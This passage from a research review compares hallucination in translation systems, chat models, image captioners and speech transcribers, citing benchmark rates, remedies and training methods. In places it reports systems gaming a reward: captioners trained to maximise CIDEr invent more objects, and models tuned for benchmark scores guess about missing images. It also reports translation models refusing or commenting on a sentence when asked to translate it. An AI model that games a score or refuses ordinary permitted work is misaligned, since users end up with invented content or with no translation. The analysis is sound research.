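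The same subtraction is possible whenever a model answers from a document, and it can reveal reliance on stored knowledge, which attribution misses. Attribution methods divide credit for a prediction among the input words and assign none to the model's parameters. If a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address and the model replies from memory that he is fictional, attribution may still credit the words "Sherlock Holmes" in the passage. Removing the passage gives a better test, because a reply that stays just as probable came from stored knowledge. Because explanation methods often disagree, *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024) uses both an erasure test of this kind and an attribution method to study how language models translate ambiguous pronouns.

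A closed-book question has no document to remove. Contrastive decoding could remove the question itself and favour answers that depend on it, which might discourage a generic guess such as "Portland", but it cannot supply Brenda Johnston's birthplace. It also would not obviously help with Obama and Chicago, since that wrong answer depends heavily on the name.

### What the signs have in common

Fully detached translations and unassociated errors are the most alike. In both, the relevant part of the input has little influence on the output, and that influence tends to be stronger where training data is plentiful. Repeated attempts also tend to produce different outputs. Guerreiro and colleagues found that most hallucinated translations changed when they disturbed the network slightly, and the answer to the question about Kalai's birthday changed each time it was asked.

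These similarities may reflect only uncertainty, not a shared cause. The outputs from repeated attempts are more informative. When Guerreiro and colleagues had their system try again, it usually produced a correct translation among its ten attempts, whereas DeepSeek-V3 produced three wrong birthdays. The translation system had mostly failed to use knowledge it had, while DeepSeek-V3 apparently didn't know the birthday.

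Attribution cannot establish the cause of a detached translation either. Because the shares must add up to 1, the source contribution falls whenever the words already written become more influential, even if the source's own effect has not weakened. A low average share may also be a result of the error, because once a system has written half a leaflet sentence, those words help predict the other half. Nor can a lack of source contribution explain an error in the first word, which always has a source contribution of 1 under Voita and colleagues' rule. Koehn and Knowles's software system made such an error when it translated "Look around you" as "Switches to paused".

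Interventions are better evidence, and they show a difference between the two failures. When Zhang and colleagues made a model rely more on the source, either by contrastive decoding or by directly strengthening its attention to the source, it hallucinated less. Ferrando and colleagues' "known" direction also increased attention to part of the input, the name in the question. But the model had no facts about Wilson Brown to retrieve, so it made some up.

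## Old and new systems given the same translation task

Most of the comparisons so far have set translation systems against language models doing a different task, usually answering questions from memory, so any difference between the failures could come from the task instead of the system. Giving both kinds of system the same sentences to translate removes this problem.

### Four dedicated translators and ChatGPT

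Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) made this comparison on a large scale in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*. They mainly studied M2M-100, a family of encoder–decoder systems that translate between 100 languages. Its three versions have 418 million, 1.2 billion and 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same 7.5 billion sentence pairs from the web. A fourth system, SMaLL100, has 330 million parameters and was distilled from the largest M2M model. The fifth was ChatGPT, in the gpt-3.5-turbo version available in March 2023.

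One test resembled the insertion experiment of 2018. The researchers took English sentences from Wikipedia and misspelled words, changed capital letters or added a common word at the start, then had all five systems translate the results into 31 languages. They used only sentences that every system had translated acceptably before the change. They counted a translation as a hallucination if the score on a variant of BLEU fell from above 9 for the original sentence to below 3 for the altered one.

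The other test used 2,009 unaltered sentences in each of 64 directions, half into English and half out of it. The researchers flagged a translation as detached if its source contribution, as measured by ALTI+, was unusually low, unless an outside measure of meaning or quality rated the translation highly. They flagged a translation as oscillatory if its most repeated four-word sequence appeared at least two more times than the most repeated one in the source. This test excluded ChatGPT because OpenAI does not disclose the internal values that ALTI+ requires.

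The table gives the share of unaltered sentences that led to a hallucination. *Low-resource* languages are those with little translated text to train on.

| System | Low-resource, average | Low-resource, median | Mid-resource, average | High-resource, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 2.35% | 0.57% | 0.055% | 0.005% |
| M2M, 418 million | 15.20% | 2.86% | 0.254% | 0.025% |
| M2M, 1.2 billion | 12.53% | 1.42% | 0.110% | 0.010% |
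| M2M, 12 billion | 11.22% | 2.19% | 0.034% | 0.000% |

The low-resource averages are far above the medians, so a few translation directions with very high rates account for most of the hallucinations. Among pairs without English, the 1.2-billion-parameter model hallucinated on nearly half the sentences in directions such as Romanian to Armenian, for which it had little or no training data.

The near-zero rates for high-resource languages are partly a result of the method, because the researchers set each model's threshold so that only the lowest 0.02% of its source contributions on high-resource test sets would count as suspicious. But this choice can't explain a difference between 0% and 11%.

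All three M2M models had the same training data, so they give a fairly clean test of scale. The largest has nearly 30 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its hallucination rate for low-resource languages was only slightly lower (11% against 15%). When translating into English, the 1.2-billion-parameter model hallucinated more than the smallest one (2.3% against 1.8%). The amount of training data mattered much more than model size. Scarce data also makes confabulation more likely, but in that case the data is scarce for a single fact rather than a whole language.

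### Subject matter, decoder depth and bad training data

Medical text no longer caused more hallucinations than general text. Guerreiro and colleagues compared the two in 18 translation directions, using the Wikipedia sentences and sentences about COVID-19 from scientific papers, health announcements and news. For low-resource languages, the largest M2M model hallucinated on 1.0% of the Wikipedia sentences and 0.6% of the medical ones, and the smallest on 7.8% and 6.3%. The researchers attribute this to the training data, 7.5 billion sentence pairs from the web, which cover so many subjects that medical text is no longer out of domain.

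That fits the earlier domain-shift experiments, whose systems had trained on medicine alone. Languages that hardly appear in the training data are still unfamiliar, though, and hallucinations remain common in them. These hallucinations are also more often detached, while most in mid- and high-resource languages are oscillatory.

The results for SMaLL100 bear on the idea that the decoder ignores its source. The model has the same 12-layer encoder as the M2M models but 3 decoder layers instead of 12. It was trained on about 100,000 sentence pairs per direction so that common languages would not dominate. It has under 3% of its teacher's parameters, yet it hallucinated about a fifth as often on low-resource languages. Its source contribution was also higher and stayed steady across high- and low-resource languages. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that a weak decoder has to rely more on the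 encoder's output.

This account is plausible, but the decoder and the balance of the training data changed at the same time, and either change could have produced the improvement. Fewer hallucinations also did not mean better translations. From English to Welsh, SMaLL100 scored 9.4 on the BLEU variant, while its teacher scored 26.5.

Some hallucinations could be traced to bad training data. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language. The same toxic phrases appeared in different models and for unrelated source sentences, and larger models did not reliably produce fewer of them. The researchers found "translations" that matched these outputs exactly in the web text behind the training data. Raunak and colleagues had produced this kind of copying on purpose, but here it happened by accident in a widely used system. SMaLL100 also copied some of its teacher model's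 toxic outputs, so distillation can pass the problem on.

The researchers also tried replacing each hallucination with another system's translation. Other models in the M2M family corrected oscillatory output more often than detached output, which suggests that detached output depends more on the training data the models share. ChatGPT and NLLB, a later family of multilingual encoder–decoder systems from Meta, translated the same sentences much better, especially in low-resource languages, so the source sentences could be translated.

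### How ChatGPT failed

On the altered sentences, ChatGPT had the lowest hallucination rate of the five systems for low-resource languages (0.059%, about 5 cases) and the highest for mid-resource languages (0.183%, about 42 cases). With so few cases, the ranking is less informative than the failures themselves.

Many of ChatGPT's failed outputs were in the wrong language, contained text that did not belong or were not real attempts at translation. When asked to translate a sentence about Luxembourg's independence into Vietnamese, it replied in Vietnamese that the sentence was in English and so could not be translated. When asked to translate a sentence about sharks into Lithuanian, it translated the instruction and then repeated the sentence in English. It never got stuck repeating the same text over and over, as the dedicated translation systems often did.

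ChatGPT could still produce detached output in the old sense. One English sentence said that people working in a certain state speak Italian every day and use Latin in religious ceremonies. When the researchers put the word "or" in front of it, ChatGPT's Croatian translation was about mysterious figures hiding behind the Spartacist Alliance. This translation is as unrelated to its source as the leaflet sentence, and it came from a chat model that had been through post-training.

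The vast majority of ChatGPT's hallucinations disappeared when the researchers sampled again, and the researchers attributed them to bad luck in generation. ChatGPT ran on its default settings, which choose words partly at random, while the dedicated systems used beam search. Some of the difference between the systems may therefore come from how they chose words. This could include ChatGPT's lack of loops, since random sampling had also made loops rarer in GPT-2.

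Later evidence also suggests that not all language models are free of loops. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (Tang, Chatterjee and Garg, 2025) studied ALMA-7B-R, a translation model built on Llama 2. Between 58% and 86% of the model's hallucinations were oscillatory, depending on the target language.

### Additions that fit the context

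*Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) describes subtler problems that have since appeared at Language Weaver, a translation company that uses language models. Some output repeated itself, and some contained refusals, for example because the source was vulgar or under copyright. Some translations opened with a phrase such as "Certainly!". When asked to translate the fraction "1/3" into Japanese, one model produced an explanation that no translation was needed.

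The hardest errors to notice were a few added words in otherwise correct translations. One English sentence was about the threat to world peace from "the acceleration of its nuclear and ballistic missile program". The Dutch version attributed the programme to North Korea, although the English named no country. The model apparently added the name based on something it had learned in training. The guess may have been correct, but nothing in the sentence supported it, and the company notes that adding a country's name in this way could be politically sensitive.

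Of all the translation errors described so far, the Dutch sentence comes closest to confabulation. Unlike the leaflet sentence, which discarded almost everything in its source, it kept everything and added a specific claim. Other additions look more like "Chinese hamster", where the words already written made a familiar phrase likely. One Italian translation added that a balcony's sea view was "breathtaking", a cliché of holiday advertising that a model could produce without any information about the balcony.

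Some additions are good translation. Human translators often spell out what foreign readers would not understand, and the models sometimes do the same, expanding "NSW" to "New South Wales" or "Biden's DOJ" to "Biden's Department of Justice". Vasileva and Sim tried to find unsupported additions by flagging two or more consecutive words that matched nothing in the source. In 197 English–Italian segments, this caught 17 of 22 additions but raised 59 false alarms, only 3 of which were helpful explanations in the strict sense. Many others came from imperfect word matching or ordinary differences between the languages, such as three Italian words for the English "get".

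Any count of such errors therefore depends on how researchers define a hallucination. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict definition that covers any output that does not follow logically from the source. If the source is "it is cold and wet", then "it is cold and windy" is a hallucination, but "it is cold" is not. The North Korea sentence would count under this definition, as would every wrong date or number. The tests on M2M would have missed most of those dates and numbers.

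Chat models can also switch tasks partway through a translation. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (2026), a project to adapt a test for AI agents to other languages, reports that a language model answered a question it was supposed to translate, inserting "Honolulu, Quincy". A system trained only on sentences paired with their translations has not learned to answer questions.

### What newer benchmarks count

Large language models produce unfaithful translations so rarely in well-covered languages that researchers have to search for them. In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had four commercial models translate about 4 million English sentences into 11 languages. Three other models screened the 16 million translations, and professional linguists checked those that at least two of the three had flagged. The linguists confirmed 5,435 hallucinations, or about one in 3,000 translations.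 The real rate may be somewhat higher because the screening can miss cases.

Wrong-language output made up about two-thirds of the cases from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For Qwen3-Max, 69% of cases were invented additions. One model, translating "I got a Sky Q Mini Box" into Chinese, added that the box was bought on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. The scheme has no separate category for translations wholly unrelated to their source, so it doesn't show how many additions were detached in the older sense.

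Wu and colleagues then had 17 models translate the sentences behind these 5,435 cases, and the models hallucinated on between 33% and 84% of them. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the sentences were chosen after a leading model had failed on them. Selection has the opposite effect on their finding that leading models hallucinate on almost none of the sentences in older benchmarks, which were built from the output of older translation systems. Newer models may fail on different sentences. Still, the near-zero rates show that whatever made the older systems fail on those sentences does not affect the leading models.

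Less common languages remain difficult, and recent evaluations differ on which kind of system handles them better. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) had GPT-5.4 compare translations blind in 40 languages, and it preferred GPT-5.2-chat's to NLLB's in 94.8% of cases. OpenAI made both GPT models, which may have biased the result. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) scored translations by their overlap with human ones. Google's dedicated translation system did best for most languages. The language models were generally not competitive on low-resource languages, though GPT-5.4 came first for translation into Burmese and Kinyarwanda.

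In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored about 90 on high- and medium-resource languages and 75.4 on African and South American ones, where the next-best model scored 43.7. All three evaluations measured quality and did not count hallucinations, but they show that many newer models still translate worst in the languages where M2M hallucinated most.

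Researchers also still study detached output. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) had eight encoder–decoder systems, but no chat models, translate 1,485 Sinhala sentences into English. They then ran a detector that flags a translation if even one word seems unsupported. It flagged 51 translations from the best system, a version of NLLB, and 433 from the worst. They point out that these flags are not confirmed hallucinations. On their artificial test data, the detector flagged 4.5% of faithful translations, which would be about 67 in a set of this size. The best system's 51 flags could therefore all be false alarms, but the worst system's 433 could not plausibly all be.

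*HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) should soon make more reliable counts possible, because professional translators marked the hallucinated passages in its 350,959 translations, which cover 38 language pairs.

### Teaching a model to avoid its own hallucinations

The work on ALMA-7B-R is more informative about causes, because it changed the training of a single model. Tang and colleagues had the model translate millions of English news sentences and used an automatic measure of meaning to pick out translations that had little to do with their source. Native speakers confirmed that 97% of the flagged Chinese translations and 87% of the German ones had severe errors. For each bad translation, the model produced 40 more attempts, and the researchers kept the one closest in meaning to the source. They then trained the model on the resulting pairs. Apart from a term that gives more weight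 to pairs with a larger difference in quality, the training loss for each pair is

loss = −log P(good | source) − log σ(β · log [P(good | source) / P(bad | source)])

The first term makes the good translation more probable. The second rewards the model for widening the gap between the two translations. The function σ rises from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the gap counts. The researchers mixed in the pairs from ALMA's original training to preserve general quality.

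The table gives the number of hallucinations on the same test set of up to half a million new sentences, with NLLB for comparison.

| System | Czech | German | Icelandic | Russian | Chinese | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, 3.3 billion | 471 | 732 | 1,459 | 252 | 38,302 | 1.743% |
| ALMA-7B-R | 179 | 39 | 388 | 196 | 2,192 | 0.127% |
| ALMA-7B-R after the new training | 4 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 80 | 0.005% |

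The training removed 96% of the hallucinations and hardly changed general quality. It also removed 89% in French, Italian and Spanish, which were not in the new training data. These reductions may be overstated, because the same measure was used to select the training examples and to score the results. With a looser definition of hallucination the reduction was 75%, but a separate detector of repeated phrases also found fewer hallucinations.

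Training only on the good translations was much less effective. On a second set of sentences, it lowered the average hallucination rate from 0.127% to 0.078%, but hallucinations became more common in Czech, German and Icelandic. Training only on the gap between good and bad translations caused a collapse in Russian, with over 80,000 hallucinations. The model needed both good translations to copy and its own bad ones to avoid. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments on older systems had suggested the same.

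Choosing the best of the 40 further attempts replaced 99.6% of ALMA's hallucinations with acceptable translations. The model could therefore translate nearly all of these sentences, even though it had failed the first time. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins had found the same for most hallucinations of a small German–English system.

Wei and colleagues' three-way reward reduced Llama's false answers to closed-book questions mainly by making it abstain, whereas ALMA could write a better translation instead of abstaining.

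Tang and colleagues found that NLLB, a traditional translation system, hallucinated nearly 14 times as often as ALMA, which is based on a language model. Most of that gap comes from Chinese. Without Chinese, the ratio is about 3.6, and in Russian the two systems have similar rates. These results don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that translators based on language models are more prone to hallucination than traditional ones.

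### Too many differences at once

None of these comparisons shows which feature of a language model changed the way it fails. ChatGPT has no separate encoder, learned mostly from ordinary text instead of sentence pairs, is much larger than the M2M models and went through post-training. It also received a written instruction and chose its output by a different method. ALMA and NLLB likewise differ in design, size and training data. To separate these factors, which none of these studies did, researchers would have to train both designs on the same sentence pairs, then add general pretraining and post-training one at a time.

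Among the new failures, refusals and remarks to the user almost certainly come from post-training, because collections of sentence pairs contain few examples of either. Wrong-language output is harder to explain. It was the most common failure of some commercial models, but the M2M systems, which were never trained to follow instructions, produced it too, mainly when translating out of English. Wu and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning makes it worse, partly because DeepSeek's R1 confused languages more than V3, the model it was built from. They also found that models tend to confuse similar languages, writing Spanish instead of Portuguese or Chinese instead of Japanese, which suggests that the confusion starts with what the models learned from text before post-training.

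## Captioning and speech transcription

Systems that caption images or transcribe speech have an encoder and a decoder, as neural translation systems do. If the language patterns a translation decoder has learned can outweigh the source sentence, those learned by a captioning or transcription decoder should be able to outweigh the image or recording. Researchers have studied both tasks in small specialized systems and later in large multimodal ones, so the two tasks can also show whether this cause of hallucination persists in the larger systems.

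### Objects that are not in the picture

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, tested systems that describe a photograph in one sentence. One system wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a photograph with no bench in it. They named this error *object hallucination* and proposed two measures of it, together called CHAIR:

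CHAIR_i = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

The caption names three objects (woman, phone and bench), one of which is absent from the image, so its CHAIR_i is 1/3. It also counts as one faulty caption in CHAIR_s. The measures cover only 80 kinds of everyday object, and an object counts as present if it appears in the image's labels or in any of the human captions. The measures don't count wrong colours, actions or numbers.

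On the standard test, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions named an absent object, depending on the system. When the test images showed pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training, the TopDown system's rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3%. The invented objects, such as a surfboard on a beach, usually suited the scene, so these captions are more like the Dutch translation that added North Korea than like the leaflet sentence.

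To look for the cause, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two further models: an image model that predicted objects from the image alone, and a language model that predicted each word from the preceding words alone. An error's *image consistency* is the probability the image model assigned to the wrong word. Its *language consistency* is 1 divided by the word's rank among the language model's predictions. One caption described "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork". "Fork" was the language model's first choice, so its language consistency is 1, but the image model's main predictions were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table.

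They then compared five versions of TopDown, four of them with parts removed. Versions that named more absent objects made errors more like the language model's, while those that named fewer made errors more like the image model's. The names of absent objects tended to come late in the caption, on average at the sixth word of nine, and often followed a word that suggested them, as "sitting" suggests a dining table.

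This pattern fits a decoder that relies on its own previous words, but five versions of one system are a small sample, and two results suggest a different explanation. Removing the features that record where things are in the image raised CHAIR_s from 14.2% to 25.7%, so the quality of the visual input mattered a great deal. A version that received the image at every word also did slightly worse than one that received it only at the start (25.7% against 23.6%), although repeating the image should help a decoder that loses information about it while generating the caption.

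### Better scores, more invented objects

Developers of captioning systems often added a second stage of training that rewarded the system for writing captions with high CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions. The table shows how this stage affected the five systems that Rohrbach and colleagues tested with and without it.

| System | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | CHAIR_s before | CHAIR_s after |
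|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

CIDEr scores rose in all five systems, and object hallucination rose in three of them. Wang and Sennrich's minimum risk training also trains a system on its own output, but it had made hallucinations less common, so the choice of reward seems to matter more than training on the system's own output. CIDEr only lightly penalizes naming an absent object, and guessing a likely object raises the score whenever the object is there. This is a form of the incentive to guess, even though the system had a source to consult. The caption with the invented bench scored 0.87, while "A woman is talking on a cell phone" scored 0.54.

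Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, found that models pretrained on millions of images with text still named an absent object in about 10% of their captions. For VinVL, pretrained on 6.5 million image–text pairs, the rate was 10.0% on familiar kinds of image and 21.2% on unfamiliar ones, and CIDEr training raised the rate on unfamiliar ones to 32.1%. For BLIP, pretrained on 129 million pairs, the rate was 8.9% on familiar kinds and 10.5% on unfamiliar ones. The two models differ in more than the amount of pretraining data, but BLIP's smaller gap resembles the case of the large translation systems for which medical text was no longer unfamiliar.

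Dai and colleagues also changed the image encoder while keeping the text decoder's design the same. An encoder that was no larger but divided the picture into smaller patches lowered CHAIR_s from 17.9% to 14.7%, so this part of the error came from what the encoder gave the decoder.

### Language habits or weak vision

Most multimodal chat models attach an image encoder to a language model already trained on a large amount of text. The language model therefore has strong language priors before it processes any images, and many researchers regard these priors as the main cause of object hallucination.

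Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) defend this view in *NoLan*. They took yes/no questions about objects that the open model LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and tested whether its image encoder, used alone, could detect the object. It was right 83% of the time, and they conclude that the language decoder is mainly at fault. This evidence is much weaker than it looks, because a detector that always answered "present" would have done almost as well. The precision and recall they report (83.7% and 98.3%) imply that the object was present in about 82% of these cases, and that the encoder reported the object as present in about 85% of the cases where it was absent.

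They also compared LLaVA's predictions with and without the image. The two differed less when the answer was wrong (an average divergence of 0.46) than when it was right (1.20). In one example, a picture showed Snow White with six dwarfs, but the model counted seven, and it gave the same number without the picture. But predictions would also stay close to the text-only ones if the encoder supplied little useful information, so the comparison does not show which part failed.

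Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Priors*, varied the quality of the image input and the vision encoder. Adding noise, lowering the resolution or substituting a weaker encoder reduced LLaVA's accuracy on object questions from 84.2% to between 73.9% and 82.2%. A stronger encoder raised it to 86.4%. Vision quality is therefore a cause of these errors, but the stronger encoder removed only about a seventh of them.

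The two explanations are less opposed than this debate suggests. As a simple model, the odds between two candidate words can be written as

odds given the image = odds from language alone × support from the image

Suppose that an image shows a carrot, but language alone favours "fork" over "carrot" by 10 to 1. If the image favours "carrot" by 5 to 1, the combined odds favour "fork" by 2 to 1. A better encoder that favoured "carrot" by 20 to 1 would correct the error, and so would a decoder that favoured "fork" by only 3 to 1. Correcting the error by improving one component therefore doesn't show that the other was sound.

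Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied both the visual evidence and the misleading context in *DO-Bench*, and their results fit this model. They made 124 artificial scenes, each containing an unexpected object and missing an expected one. They strengthened the visual evidence by cropping the picture around the unexpected object, and strengthened the misleading context with sentences ranging from "I suspect there is no" such object to "I am certain" there is none. In one family of models, cropping reduced false denials of the object at every level of misleading context, and stronger context increased them at every level of cropping. The two effects were roughly independent in most of these models.

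LLaVA-1.5 (7B) scored 22 out of 100 for resistance to misleading context, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81, GPT-5.2 85 and a Gemini 3 Flash model 91. However, a model that gives in to a user's "I am certain" may be deferring to the user rather than following a language habit.

Pictures that contradict common sense avoid this difficulty. In *CDH-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered 93.3% of yes/no questions correctly for ordinary pictures and 63.7% for pictures that contradict common sense. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy did not drop on yes/no questions (87.7% and 90.3%), but it fell from 89.0% to 81.7% on multiple-choice questions. Strong expectations thus still override pictures in some leading models, though an image encoder trained mostly on ordinary pictures may also contribute to these errors.

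Other causes lie in the connection between picture and text. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined a common method of encoding position that makes distant items in the input influence each other less. Models usually read an image row by row from the top, so the top ends up farthest from the question. Xing and colleagues pasted the same objects at different places in a picture and asked whether they were there. The number of correct answers ranged from 1,013 at the worst position to 1,563 at the best, and answers were more accurate for objects in the lower part. When they trained a model to read the image in reverse order, answers were more accurate for objects in the upper part. This is good evidence that reading order caused the difference, because nothing else had changed.

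Post-training can contribute as well. Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*, argue that training a model only to produce answers lets it learn shortcuts from the question's wording. They also trained models to predict the question from the image, a task where those shortcuts don't help. The image's measured contribution to the answer rose by 9%, but CHAIR_s improved by only 2.2 points.

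### Contrasting images and shifting attention

If language habits cause the errors, subtracting them should help. *Visual contrastive decoding* is the image version of the method that Zhang and colleagues tried in translation. It runs the model twice, once with the real image and once with a noisy copy, and scores each candidate word y as

(1 + α) · z(y | image) − α · z(y | noisy image)

where z is the model's raw score for a word. The method also discards any word whose probability is below a set fraction of the top word's.

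Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, called the gains from contrastive decoding on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about objects, highly misleading. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, examined why. Of 9,000 questions, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "yes" to 257, and contrastive decoding pushed 96.5% of these answers further towards "yes". The model's overall accuracy implies that it also wrongly answered "no" about 1,050 times. A general push towards "yes" can therefore raise the score without removing any invented object. Adding the same constant to every answer worked better than any of the three contrastive methods tested.

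The next table gives CHAIR_s for detailed descriptions of 500 images. Long descriptions have more room for errors than single sentences, so the figures are not comparable with those from 2018.

| Method of choosing words | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling that only discards unlikely words | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
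| Greedy search | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Discarding unlikely words did more than the full method, and always taking the most probable word did best. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with random numbers of similar size, LLaVA's rate was 51.4%, lower than with the contrast itself. The detailed analysis covers one fairly old model, but the captioning results agree across three models. These results remove one of the main practical arguments for the idea that language habits cause object hallucination, though they don't refute it, because the noisy copy may be a poor way to isolate those habits. Ren and colleagues' remedy, which subtracts predictions made with no image, was not tested, but its gains on POPE need the same check.

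Attention to the image is also a less reliable sign than it seemed. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that LLaVA-1.5 attends less to the image, on average, when it names an absent object. But attention to the image falls as a description proceeds, and absent objects tend to come late. At the same position in the text, the model usually attended to the image at least as much when naming absent objects as when naming real ones. The source contribution in translation also falls from word to word, so comparisons of single words there need the same correction for position.

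Zohrabi and colleagues report that forcing a model to attend more to the image can reduce invented objects but often makes the text less fluent. They instead trained a detector to choose among descriptions the model produced normally, which removed more invented objects. The model could often write a more faithful description without any change to its internals, much as the translation model ALMA could usually produce a good translation on another attempt.

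### Invented speech

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is an encoder–decoder system that transcribes speech. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through it in April and May 2023. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers transcribed each recording twice, looked for passages that differed between the two runs, and checked them by hand.

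They found invented passages in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses any passage that Whisper invented identically both times. Typically the transcript began accurately and then continued with words that nobody had spoken. Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" after "Cinderella danced with the prince and..." In another recording, a speaker was unsure whether a boy would take an umbrella, and the transcript went on to describe a man who killed a number of people.

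The researchers coded 38% of the 312 faulty transcripts as harmful. Of the 312, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% invented names, relationships or health conditions, and 8% false authority, such as thanks to viewers or links to websites. Some transcripts contained more than one kind of harm.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the comparison group. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that long pauses contributed, since 41% of the average recording from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% in the other group. Using a statistical model, they found a modest link. That difference in silence multiplies the estimated odds of an invented passage by about 1.3, while ten additional spoken words multiply them by about 1.75.

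In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, the system invented passages for only 12 of the 187 recordings. Chance can't explain the drop, because Whisper had failed on 125 of the 187 in both earlier runs. Five other companies' services invented nothing comparable on the same recordings, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had chosen these recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison could not show where the other services fail.

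### Sound without speech

Recordings that contain no speech give a cleaner test, because the correct transcript is empty and any text is an error. Whisper's large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of such recordings in a study by Barański and colleagues, *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), as cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Common outputs were repeated acknowledgements, subtitle phrases and applause markers. With nothing to transcribe, the system falls back on text that is frequent in its training data, as the medical translator fell back on leaflets. Barański and colleagues also describe *looping*, the speech version of oscillatory output, and propose a filter that removes the most common invented phrases.

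Repairs at more than one point in the system have reduced Whisper's hallucinations. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found that the encoder's internal states carry information about whether Whisper will invent text. Shifting those states cut the hallucination rate for large-v3 from 86.9% to 27.3% on their non-speech recordings, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) adjusts particular attention heads, the units that control which information a network uses, and reports a reduction of over 80% with no loss of accuracy. These results show that Whisper can be made to stay silent far more often, but, as with pictures, neither repair shows that the remaining parts were faultless.

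The problem has persisted beyond Whisper's early versions. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes Whisper as still widely used, including to produce transcripts for training other systems, which may learn to hallucinate from them. Newer speech models from other developers also hallucinate. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, tested several models on a set of noise recordings. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the files, and Funasr-ASR did so for 29.3%. Training can make the failure much rarer. The study's own model, which was trained to represent how uncertain the signal is, wrote text for 4.5% of the files.

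### When there is no input to outweigh

These cases make it likely that one cause of error persisted from older decoders to newer ones. When the source gives little or no evidence, decoders tend to continue with text that their training made likely. How much this contributes is uncertain, because better encoders, a different reading order and a simpler way of choosing words all reduce the same errors.

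Multimodal chat models also fail in a way closer to closed-book confabulation. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. When repeatedly asked to diagnose nonexistent medical images, Gemini 3 Pro often reported serious conditions such as melanoma. The researchers distinguish this from hallucination because the model invents the input itself instead of a detail within it.

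Such inventions can raise benchmark scores. On six benchmarks of visual understanding, leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. A small text-only model, trained on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. When models can do this well without the images, developers who train for high scores have little reason to make a model report that an image is missing, and the incentive is again to guess.

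A missing picture or a silent recording still differs from a closed-book question because the input itself shows that there is nothing to describe or transcribe. A system that used its input properly would therefore stop. A question about Adam Kalai's birthday contains no such sign, so making the model rely more on its input would not help it decide when to abstain.

The remedy suggested by captioning would also be risky for closed-book question answering. A captioning decoder that relies less on the associations it learned from text may stop adding forks to plates of broccoli, because it can use the picture instead. A model giving a closed-book answer has no other source to use. The associations that produce a false birthday for Kalai are of the same kind as those that produce the right one for Einstein, so weakening them all would make the model lose true answers along with false ones.

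## How one word came to cover both failures, and what it did to research

Researchers apply the word "hallucination" to the leaflet sentence, the invented fork, the words Whisper added to silent recordings and the false dissertation title. Critics say that the word hides the causes of these errors and slows work on them. If they are right, the word may have led people to look for one cause and one fix where there were several. But the word, though vague, may also have had little effect on the work researchers did.

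### From fingerprints to chatbots

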